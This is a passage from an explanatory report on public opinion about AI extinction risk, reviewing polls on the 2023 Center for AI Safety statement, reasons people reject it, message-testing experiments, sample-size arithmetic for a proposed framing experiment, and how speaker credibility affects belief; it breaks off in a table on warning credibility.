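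Everyday issues are hard to displace even when a question allows more than two answers. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) regularly asks adults in Britain to select the important issues facing the country. From 7 October to 1 November 2026, 90% chose the cost of living, 79% the health service and 71% the economy (ONS, 2026). These have been the top three since the question began in October 2022, and the warnings of September did not change that. The share choosing employment rose quickly, from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026, according to ONS. Some of that increase could be worry about AI, recorded as concern about jobs.

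People can want action on a danger they don't think about much. In January 2022, YouGov found that 72% of Britons wanted the government to have contingency plans for the bees dying out, although only 16% thought it one of the most likely causes of extinction. Quinnipiac found 86% support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. As with the questions about concern, respondents didn't have to give up anything they wanted more. Politicians who treat such a result as a demand for action may find that few voters reward them for acting.

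Salience can change suddenly. Jain compares AI with abortion in the United States, where polls did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until it happened. A colleague of his worries that only a crisis would make AI salient in the same way. The British response to the invasion of Ukraine gives some support to this, though it concerned which disaster people thought likely, not which issue would decide their vote.

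### Telling people that AI outranks their first choice

No one in these polls heard a speaker dispute their ranking, so the polls show the views a speaker would face, not how people would respond. Even so, the question formats resemble the two main kinds of claim. A parity claim is like a question that rates each danger separately, because a listener can accept that AI belongs beside nuclear war without seeing nuclear war as any less dangerous. Accepting a ranking claim that AI is worse means moving nuclear war down, as in a question that allows only one choice. In April 2023, AI got 46% on the first kind of question and 4% on the second.

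Listeners may also assume that a speaker who says only that AI is "more dangerous" is talking about likelihood. At least 39% of Americans rank nuclear war above AI on that measure, but some of them might accept the claim if it were about the worst case.

Reactions also depend on which danger AI is compared with. Nuclear war is the top choice of Republicans and ties with climate change among Democrats, so saying AI is worse than nuclear war contradicts many people in both parties. Saying AI is a bigger threat than climate change would divide the parties, because in 2025 Democrats were more than four times as likely to pick climate change as AI, while Republicans were somewhat more likely to pick AI. To many Democrats, the claim could sound like an attempt to play down climate change, especially if it came from the head of an AI company, a group most Americans distrust.

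Persuading more people that AI will probably end humanity may not by itself make them treat it as a higher priority, since most voters who already believed this did not consider it a top issue. A speaker who wants to raise AI's priority would probably do better to connect the danger to something people expect to happen to them. Quinnipiac's result suggests starting with people who misuse AI, since they worry more Americans than AI agents acting alone do.

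## Reactions to the statement that AI belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war

If parity claims are easier to accept than ranking claims, people should widely agree with the best-studied parity claim about AI, the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety released in May 2023. Pollsters have since asked people in ten countries about this statement or a very similar one.

### What the signatories agreed to

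The 22-word statement calls for the world to make reducing the danger of human extinction by AI "a global priority", and places it "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety kept it short on purpose. The organisation explained in the introduction that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared that concern.

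The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders of Meta. Some signatories, such as the climate scientist Alan Robock and the former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs Angela Kane, had spent their careers on other dangers.

The statement contains no probability, no date, no definition of AI and no policy. Even "alongside" is vague, since two problems can be listed together without deserving the same amount of money or attention. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was more specific in the press release, calling for "the same level of effort" that the world has put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

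Equal priority doesn't imply equal likelihood. A 10% chance of a pandemic that kills 50 million people gives 5 million expected deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion, so a 1 in 1,600 chance of it gives the same expected toll. Judged by expected deaths, someone could consistently want equal priority for both while thinking extinction 160 times less likely.

The signatories disagreed widely about the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who puts the chance of extinction from AI above 90%, said in Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI* that the statement sounds true whether the problem is more or less under control or AI is going to kill everyone by default. That made it, he said, "a tent large enough to include me". The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he doesn't believe AI threatens human extinction. He had taken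 the statement to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, is "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He seems to have paid more attention to the comparison than to the word "extinction".

Schneier was surprised that the *New York Times* and the BBC both led with extinction. Other headlines kept the comparison with nuclear war but turned the statement's claim about priority into one about the size of the risk. Business Insider headlined Gendron's (2023) article *AI poses 'extinction' risk comparable to nuclear war*, and Engadget's headline was *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*.

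Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics, rejected the statement outright. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, he said there was no evidence of an existential threat, and that looking for one distracts from the inaccurate and prejudiced systems already used in policing and job interviews. Many members of the public also said that other problems deserve attention.

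### How many people agree

Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults about the statement on 2 and 3 June 2023, starting three days after its release. It recruited them through Prolific, a paid survey website, and advertised only "a survey about current attitudes" to avoid attracting people with a special interest in AI. It then adjusted the results to match the adult population on age, education, party and other characteristics. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When the question was about support instead of agreement, the estimates were 58% in favour and 22% opposed.

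Many people who agreed with the statement can't have been very worried. In the same poll, 68% worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all, so at least 27% of Americans both agreed with the statement and worried little. People could also agree without thinking extinction likely. When asked for the chance that AI would cause it by 2100, half gave 15% or less, and the most common answer was around 1%. The mean was 26% because a minority gave very high figures.

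Elsewhere, agreement ranged from about 40% to 80%. The highest figure comes from Australia, where Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024), in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, reworded the statement to call AI risk a priority "on par with" pandemics and nuclear war. The highest American figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, commissioned by a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Dupont (2023) polled Britain in *AI Safety Paper*, and the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation surveyed nine countries together in *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*. One of the lowest figures comes from students, in the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* by Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024).

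| Who answered | When | Agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US adults (Elsey and Moss) | June 2023 | 59% |
| US voters (AI Policy Institute) | July 2023 | 70% |
| British adults (Dupont) | 2023 | 48% |
| Adults in nine countries (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation) | October 2023 | 40% (Germany) to 56% (South Korea) |
| Australian adults (Noetel and colleagues) | Early 2024 | 80% |
| Harvard undergraduates (Hirabayashi and colleagues) | April 2024 | About 40% |

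Lower agreement doesn't always mean more opposition. In Dupont's poll, only 12% of Britons disagreed and 40% took neither side. Americans in the Rethink Priorities poll agreed more often than Britons but also disagreed twice as often. The ratio of agreement to disagreement was four to one in Britain and a little over two to one in America. The difference may arise because people who take surveys for pay are readier to give an opinion, or because the two questions offered different answer options. There is also some doubt about the nine-country figures, because the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation quotes the sentence without the words "from AI". If the questionnaire left them out too, some people may have been agreeing to something broader.

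Respondents can agree that something should be a global priority without giving up anything else. When Dupont asked Britons to choose three issues on which politicians should do more, 4% chose regulating new technologies such as AI, while 50% chose hospital waiting lists. He thinks this test is too demanding, since other abstract causes scored just as badly. His respondents also rated the danger of AI coming into conflict with humans above an asteroid strike and below the more traditional global catastrophes. Many Britons evidently accept that AI belongs on the list of global risks but don't consider it as great a risk as nuclear war.

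At Harvard, Hirabayashi and colleagues also asked students to describe their biggest concerns about generative AI in their own words. They sorted 44 answers under job loss and 9 under extinction. About 40% of the 273 students in the sample had agreed with the statement. Students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree, but the survey can't show whether the class persuaded them or worried students chose the class.

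### Why some people disagreed

Rethink Priorities then ran a new survey to find out why people objected to the statement. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Moss and Sleegers (2023) asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with it and why. For the 342 who disagreed, they tagged each explanation with every theme it mentioned.

| Reason given | Share of those who disagreed |
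| --- | --- |
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

These percentages are shares of the people who disagreed, so the 36% is about 11% of everyone surveyed. Similarly, the 23.4% is not the share of Americans who think AI can't cause extinction. In the June poll, 13% put the chance at exactly zero.

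Many of those who mentioned other priorities were objecting to the comparison. One wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad", another that it was "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war", and a third that it was unfair to put AI on the same scale as large world crises. All three were responding to a claim about how bad AI is, which the statement doesn't contain.

Moss and Sleegers suggest that people could take "alongside" to mean that AI is just as important as pandemics and nuclear war, that it is in roughly the same class, or that it should have some place in a broader portfolio of risks. Only the first reading conflicts with the belief that nuclear war is worse. The objectors seem to have understood the statement as ranking the risks equally and compared that with their own ranking. Some still thought the risks of AI worth considering, so they might support action on AI even though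 they rejected the statement.

Others objected that the statement leaves out other dangers, and climate change came up particularly often. One person thought it would make humans extinct long before AI could, and another wanted AI's resources diverted to it. The words "such as" leave room for climate change, and the signatories included Robock and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, who evidently did not feel that the statement slighted their cause. But a listener who hears two examples may well assume that the speaker chose the most important ones. Pandemics would then be an odd choice, since more Americans picked climate change than a pandemic as a likely cause of extinction in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

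Adding climate change to the statement might not have helped. In the discussion under the study, one reader said its absence was probably the statement's biggest problem. Another replied that naming it would put off people on the right who dislike the subject and people on the left who would think the comparison diminished it. Moss answered that nobody knows the size or even the direction of the effect, although it would take little to find out.

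Among the younger half of the objectors, 43% said that other priorities mattered more, compared with 28% of the older half. The median age was 30, so the older half includes people in their early thirties. The researchers were looking for any differences they could find and want a larger study to confirm this one. The age difference fits the June poll, in which 18- to 24-year-olds were the most likely to disagree, although a majority of them still agreed.

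Another common objection was that AI was not yet a threat. One respondent recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. Another couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. Nearly 8% of objectors said both that AI was not yet a threat and that other problems mattered more, the most common pair of objections in the study. Moss and Sleegers were struck by how many concluded that there was no need to worry about AI now because it could not cause extinction today. They advise speakers to explain why preparation has to start early. Hendrycks had tried to do this in the press release by pointing out that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, but survey respondents saw only the statement.

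These explanations are limited evidence. People often form an opinion first and find reasons for it later, so someone who complains about the comparison with nuclear war might have found a different objection had it been left out. The sample was also small and unweighted. More importantly for a speaker, the researchers did not code the comments of people who agreed with the statement, so they counted some of the people the comparison put off but none of those it may have won over.

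### Before and after a talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. After his 13-minute talk, the Harvard physics teacher Greg Kestin spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an anonymous survey that attendees took before and after the event. The survey included the 2023 statement word for word.

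Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. The share who agreed with the sentence rose from 93% to 96%, a net gain of two people. Only six had not agreed at the start, so agreement had little room to rise. Strong agreement had more room and rose from 65 people to 76.

Respondents also estimated the probability that future AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the median answer rose by one range, from a midpoint of 50% to one of 70%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

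This audience's reactions are weak evidence of how the public would react. People who spend an evening on a book with that title are probably already interested in the danger. Their median estimate before Soares spoke was 50%, whereas the American public's in 2023 was 15% for extinction by 2100. All but one of them had heard or read some of the arguments before. Kestin and Soares suggest that the gap between their attendees and the 70% in the AI Policy Institute's poll may partly reflect growing concern as the technology has advanced. That is possible, but self-selection could explain the whole gap.

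The most promising result for campaigners came from the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, with an average rise of 12 percentage points. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. However, the newcomers had also chosen to come, and they began with estimates much like everyone else's. No comparison group heard a different talk, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Another 40 people took the first survey but not the second, and some may have left early because they were unconvinced.

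### A test that nobody seems to have run

Everyone in the Harvard study saw the same sentence both times, so any change came from the event, not from the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. The polls can't isolate the effect of the comparison either. No study appears to have compared the 2023 sentence with a version that ends at "global priority". Moss and Sleegers proposed experiments of this kind in August 2023. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people, but it compared themes, such as jobs and mental health.

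The follow-up survey gives a rough idea of how much the comparison could be lowering agreement. If everyone who objected that other priorities matter more had agreed with the shorter sentence, agreement would have been about 11 points higher. The actual effect is probably smaller, because the phrase "global priority" alone is enough to make people think of other priorities, and many of the objectors brought up climate change without prompting.

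There is no similar estimate of how much the comparison helps. It might help a good deal, since it makes clear that the speaker is warning of mass death. Moss and Sleegers point out that without it, people could think a warning about AI refers to smaller problems such as lost jobs.

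## Experiments and message tests on AI risk

Researchers have tested whether people respond differently to a warning of mass death from AI than to one about lost jobs. Some gave different people different texts and compared their answers. Others showed each person several warnings and asked which would move them to act. Warnings of extinction look much weaker in the second kind of test.

### Headlines about catastrophe

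Critics often say that warnings about extinction from AI draw attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting any data. The 10,800 participants came from Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

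In each experiment, one group read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

Everyone then rated AI's possible effects, but the questions changed between experiments. In February people rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this wording mixed up two questions, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential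 threats differed from those of the control group.

| What people rated | Scale | Experiment | Difference from control | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 1–5 | February | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
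| | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

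The headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not changing. Concern about present harms did not fall as a result. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are positive, although most are too small to distinguish from zero.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 in how serious people in the May experiment thought present harms would be, which deserves some attention because it narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. But the June estimate was +0.11, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way, which is hard to reconcile with a fall that large. In May, half of the participants were British and each person rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, while in June everyone was American and rated all of the statements.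 Either change might explain the difference. A small distraction effect on perceived seriousness is possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

In the June data, people thought AI was much less capable of causing a catastrophe than of causing present harms, and they thought a catastrophe was much less likely. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, even though the question asked them to suppose that each had happened. Perhaps most people put both near the top of the scale, where there is little room to show that one is worse. They may also have read "significant" as meaning significant for people like themselves. Someone who calls AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons because of its worst case may be assuming that listeners distinguish between disasters of different sizes, but these ratings on a ten-point scale show little such distinction.

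The experiments also come closest to testing whether alarm about one danger makes another look smaller, which was the worry about Gates's remark on nuclear weapons. The results are somewhat reassuring, but both dangers came from the same technology, so a headline about rogue AI could make people more suspicious of AI in general. Participants also did not have to rank the two dangers.

A survey also cannot show what happens to budgets and laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots like people, accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether talk of catastrophe affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically"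 come at the expense of present ones.

### Making people choose between messages

When campaigners ask people to rate their messages one by one, nearly every message tends to get high marks, which makes it hard to tell which is best. Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, avoids this by making people choose between messages. Trippenbach and colleagues used it with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Trippenbach works at the Seismic Foundation, a group that wants the public to press for AI regulation.

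They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. For each question, the respondent saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling in getting them to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

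If a respondent sees messages A, B, C and D and picks A as best and D as worst, the researcher learns that they rank A above the other three, and B and C above D. That settles five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. Over 15 questions, each respondent settles 75 pairs, though some pairs come up more than once.

Each person saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, so each of the 18 came up a little over three times per person and about 3,500 times in all. The simplest way to score a message is

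score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

If a message appeared 3,500 times and people chose it as best 1,200 times and worst 700 times, it would score (1,200 − 700) ÷ 3,500, or about +0.14. A message that people chose equally often as best and worst would score zero. Analysts often fit a statistical model to the choices instead of counting them, but the logic is the same.

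Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also did well, and did so more consistently across the three wordings than any other theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in between. People tended to choose inequality, mental health and extinction as the worst themes, and extinction scored lowest overall.

The ranking of themes varied with age and politics. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and those aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. The paper's summary therefore overstates the result slightly when it calls extinction the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

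The sample is large enough to estimate precisely how Americans ranked these 18 messages, but it is much less informative about the six themes, because each theme rests on three sentences. One mental health message, written as the confession of somebody whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality, did so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Three different sentences about extinction might also have done better or worse. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that theme mattered more than style, since messages about jobs and children did well however they were phrased, but they also list the small number of messages among the study's limitations.

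### Why a preferred message may not persuade

MaxDiff scores are relative because every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so they average zero however good or bad the messages are. The top-ranked of the 18 messages could therefore be useless, and the last, whether it is about extinction or something else, might still be well worth using.

A forced choice also can't show whether a message changed anyone's mind. A translator who already worries that AI will take her work will probably choose the message about jobs every time, even though it tells her nothing new. She might pass over the message about extinction because she has never thought about it, yet that message may be the one that leaves her more worried than before. To find out, researchers would need to know what she thought beforehand or compare her with similar people who had not read the message. A MaxDiff survey has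 no such comparison group because almost everybody sees almost every message, usually several times.

The headline experiments do have a control group, and in them the extinction stories moved opinion in the intended direction. The two findings are compatible because reading about extinction can make AI seem somewhat more dangerous without making people want to sign anything.

A British trial came closer to measuring action. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. A technology founder summarised the results in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. On an index where environmental damage scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are not percentages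 of readers willing to act. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post doesn't show whether people who had read about extinction signed less often.

This agrees with Trippenbach and colleagues about extinction and disagrees with them about jobs. Their test had no environmental theme, so the two rankings can't be compared exactly, and Britons may be less anxious about work than Americans. A gap between preference and action is also a plausible explanation. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

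The forum post also cites some evidence that doesn't come from surveys. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a single proposed data centre in Pennsylvania gathered more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair because attending a protest takes much more time and money than signing a petition, and people living near a building site have an obvious reason to object to it.

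Professionals' instincts are a poor guide to which arguments people find compelling, so messages need testing. *Persuasion with Precision* (Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run for the consultancy Teneo, that tested arguments in favour of AI on 2,004 British adults. Only the argument about better public services, such as shorter waits in the National Health Service, made a measurable difference, raising support for AI from 45% to 56%. It outperformed grander visions of how AI might transform society. Of 502 people working in technology, fewer than 2% could identify more than half of the arguments that the public or politicians found most compelling.

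### The case for concrete messages

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about harms people can picture in their own lives. They give three psychological reasons not to open with extinction. People tend to avoid thoughts of their own death and become defensive when reminded of it. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of AI improving faster and faster sound like fiction. They also engage more readily with things they can connect to themselves, which is hard with an event no one has experienced.

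These explanations come from research on other subjects, such as cancer care and advertising, and the researchers say they have no direct experimental evidence that the same things happen with AI. The extinction message did badly in the message test, but any of the three explanations, or plain disbelief, could be the reason.

They also note that internet searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a very low level in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news reports about the death of a 16-year-old in California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. The researchers treat this only as an illustration, because searches follow the news and may not lead to anything lasting. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) also found in focus groups that a concrete incident persuaded people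 where warnings from company leaders had not.

Their larger aim is still to prevent catastrophe. They argue that laws passed because of harm to children or workers, such as requirements for safety testing and independent audits, could later be extended to the most dangerous systems. They accept that such a campaign might get no further than age limits for chatbots. Message tests cannot show whether it would work, because that depends on legislatures.

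The part of their argument most relevant to risk comparisons is in a footnote about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. The film affected public opinion even though nuclear war, like AI, is an extinction threat that no viewer had lived through. They argue that nuclear war was far less abstract than it seems, because every schoolchild had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of viewers could remember bombed cities.

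If that is right, a comparison with nuclear weapons might help solve the problem that the researchers describe. Most people can picture a mushroom cloud but not an AI catastrophe, so putting the two side by side may make the danger from AI more concrete. The comparison may also bring up thoughts of death that make people stop listening, or remind them that nuclear weapons have already killed people while an AI catastrophe seems to come from films. In the Seismic test, messages about weapons of mass destruction outscored messages about extinction, which slightly supports the idea that the comparison could help. However, a warning that AI could bring about such weapons is easier to picture than a claim that AI is worse than them, and the researchers suspect that worries about world events that month had raised the scores.

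### How much a frame can do

In communication research, a message's frame is the angle from which it presents an issue. Political scientists have run framing experiments on many technologies, and the results for AI suggest that one or two sentences of framing have small effects.

In an early experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI in March 2020. One group then read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both statements, in random order, and a control group read neither. Average support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.59 for the hopeful statement, 2.41 for the frightening one, 2.55 for both and 2.50 for neither.

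Responses to the hopeful and frightening sentences differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The difference between the two was 0.17 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. The researchers also showed some people pictures of household assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, friendly robots, or murderous machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures had no effect alone and a small effect when combined with the sentences. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read about the end of humanity and saw the film villains. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that a picture reinforces a message when the two have the same tone. A comparison with nuclear weapons may work similarly, strengthening a warning only for people who find the comparison apt.

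More recent experiments have focused on how framing affects support for regulation. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) described AI's effect on the environment as either good or bad to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. The positive description made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more willing to subsidise AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which telling people that scientists agree increased support for beneficial uses of AI. The 2023 statement also showed expert agreement, but on a warning, and agreement may not be equally persuasive for warnings and for claims about benefits.

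Support swings more when polls vary the policy as well as its description. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* tested eight versions of federal oversight of advanced AI with American voters in 2026, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The least popular version was national-security testing of the most capable models, which sounds most like the way governments treat weapons. But the eight versions describe somewhat different policies, so the result can't be attributed to the security language. In Britain, *UK Compass* found only one frame for AI regulation that united Green and Reform supporters, which was reining in the power of billionaires.

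Of this work, the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes closest to a comparison. FrameWorks, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, wrote seven metaphors to explain that AI can reproduce society's prejudices and tested them in 50 short interviews. One likened AI to an amplifier that turns up whatever bias is in the data. The others used steroids, a telescope, the plot of a film, a credit score, a rigged game and a saw cutting a groove in wood. All seven use something familiar to explain how AI works, but none compares how dangerous the two are.

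The institute then ran three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. People either read a short message, shown for at least 30 seconds, or went straight to the questions. The results came out in 2026, but the surveys ran between July 2022 and March 2023, when ChatGPT was new or did not yet exist, and the messages were about bias. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how people would react now to a warning of mass death.

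In a small pilot for that project, the FrameWorks Institute asked 250 people what AI was, and some described it as a conscious being that acts on its own. Each person then read one of five definitions, all of which described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. When questioned again, people understood better what AI does, and two of the definitions made them less inclined to think of it as conscious. The pilot had no control group, so some of the improvement could come from answering the same nine questions twice. Still, someone who has just learned that AI is software for finding patterns could find it absurd to hear that it is more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

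### An experiment that would isolate the comparison

No published experiment appears to have tested a warning about AI with and without a comparison to nuclear weapons, nuclear power or pandemics. Much of the research on extinction warnings has had no comparison group. *Paper summary*, a forum post, describes a survey in which American and Dutch participants all received the same material and answered questions before and after it. Kestin and Soares later used the same design at Harvard.

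In a basic experiment, researchers would randomly assign people to two groups. One would read a claim about AI alone, such as "AI could kill hundreds of millions of people". The other would read the same sentence followed by "It is more dangerous than nuclear weapons". Both groups would rate the person who made the claim and the risk from AI. Because assignment is random, any difference between the groups beyond chance would come from the added sentence.

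Even if the two groups differed, it would be unclear why, because the second group also read a longer and more emphatic message. A third group could read the first sentence followed by "It is extremely dangerous". If the comparison with nuclear weapons raises worry no more than that does, people are responding to the emphasis, and the mention of nuclear weapons adds nothing to their worry.

The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of groups. A single rating of "risk" wouldn't show which meaning people had in mind, so researchers should ask separately how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it could be and whether anyone could stop it. They should also ask about nuclear war, to see whether the comparison makes it seem less serious, and ask separately how competent and how honest the speaker seems. A comparison might well make people more worried about AI and less trusting of the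 speaker, and researchers who measured only worry would count that as a success.

Such an experiment needs a lot of people. Suppose that half of those who read the plain claim call AI a very serious risk, and the researchers want to be able to detect a change of 5 percentage points. The number needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ *d*²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares in the two groups and *d* is the difference between them. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). When both shares are close to 50%, the part in square brackets is about 0.5. So *n* is 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,570 people per group and 3,140 in total.

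The required sample size rises quickly as the effect shrinks. Detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 390 people per group, but detecting 3 points takes nearly 4,400. One extra sentence will probably have a small effect, given that five headlines about existential threats moved ratings by about a quarter of a point out of five.

Several of the existing experiments would have been too small to reliably detect modest effects. In the 2020 study of frames, people who read that AI could end humanity scored 0.09 points lower than the control group. That is about a tenth of a standard deviation, or roughly a 5-percentage-point change in a share of 50%. With fewer than 500 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size, so the lack of a significant result doesn't show that the sentence had no effect. Even the largest of the headline experiments, with 4,800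 people, had only about 1,200 in each of its four groups if they were equal in size.

Social Change Lab's original plan, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, posted on the research-funding site Manifund, divided a sample of about 1,600 people into eight groups. With 200 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more between two groups. That may be enough to distinguish the effects of a message about extinction from those of one about environmental damage, but it would miss most plausible effects of comparing AI with another technology. The plan budgeted $13,175 for recruitment, apparently for about 1,600 people in each of two countries, so one good two-group test should be affordable.

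Each additional version of the message, such as a parity claim as well as a ranking claim, or a comparison with pandemics as well as nuclear weapons, adds another 1,570 people to the experiment. To test whether the comparison works better for one kind of speaker than another, the researchers would need four groups, because each speaker has to make the claim with and without the comparison. They would be measuring the difference between two differences, each with its own error. To detect a 5-point difference in the comparison's effect between, say, a scientist and the head of an AI company, they would need about 12,500 people, four times as many as for the basic experiment.

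## How the speaker affects belief

Nobody seems to have tested whether a comparison with nuclear weapons persuades more people when it comes from a scientist than from the head of an AI company, but psychologists have studied how the speaker affects belief in other claims since the middle of the last century. Hovland and Weiss (1951) had students read articles on four disputed topics and changed only the source named on each. For example, some students were told that an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine was by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it was from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across the four topics, a net 23% of opinions moved towards the article when the named source was trustworthy, and 7% when it wasn't. A month later the gap had closed, apparently because the students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with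 its source. Later research has found such delayed persuasion by distrusted sources only under some conditions.

### Competence and honesty

A speaker's credibility has two parts, competence and honesty. American students had reason to rate Oppenheimer above *Pravda*'s editors on both, because he knew more physics and they had less reason to think he would mislead them. The head of an AI company is competent, but owns shares whose value depends on what people believe about AI, which gives listeners a reason to doubt the executive's honesty.

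A warning is good evidence of danger only if the speaker would probably have kept quiet had there been none. Probability theory puts this exactly:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that AI is as dangerous as a speaker says. The 10% is an invented figure.

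| Speaker | Would warn if the danger is real | Would warn if it isn't | Listener's belief afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert with nothing at stake | 80% | 10% | 47% |
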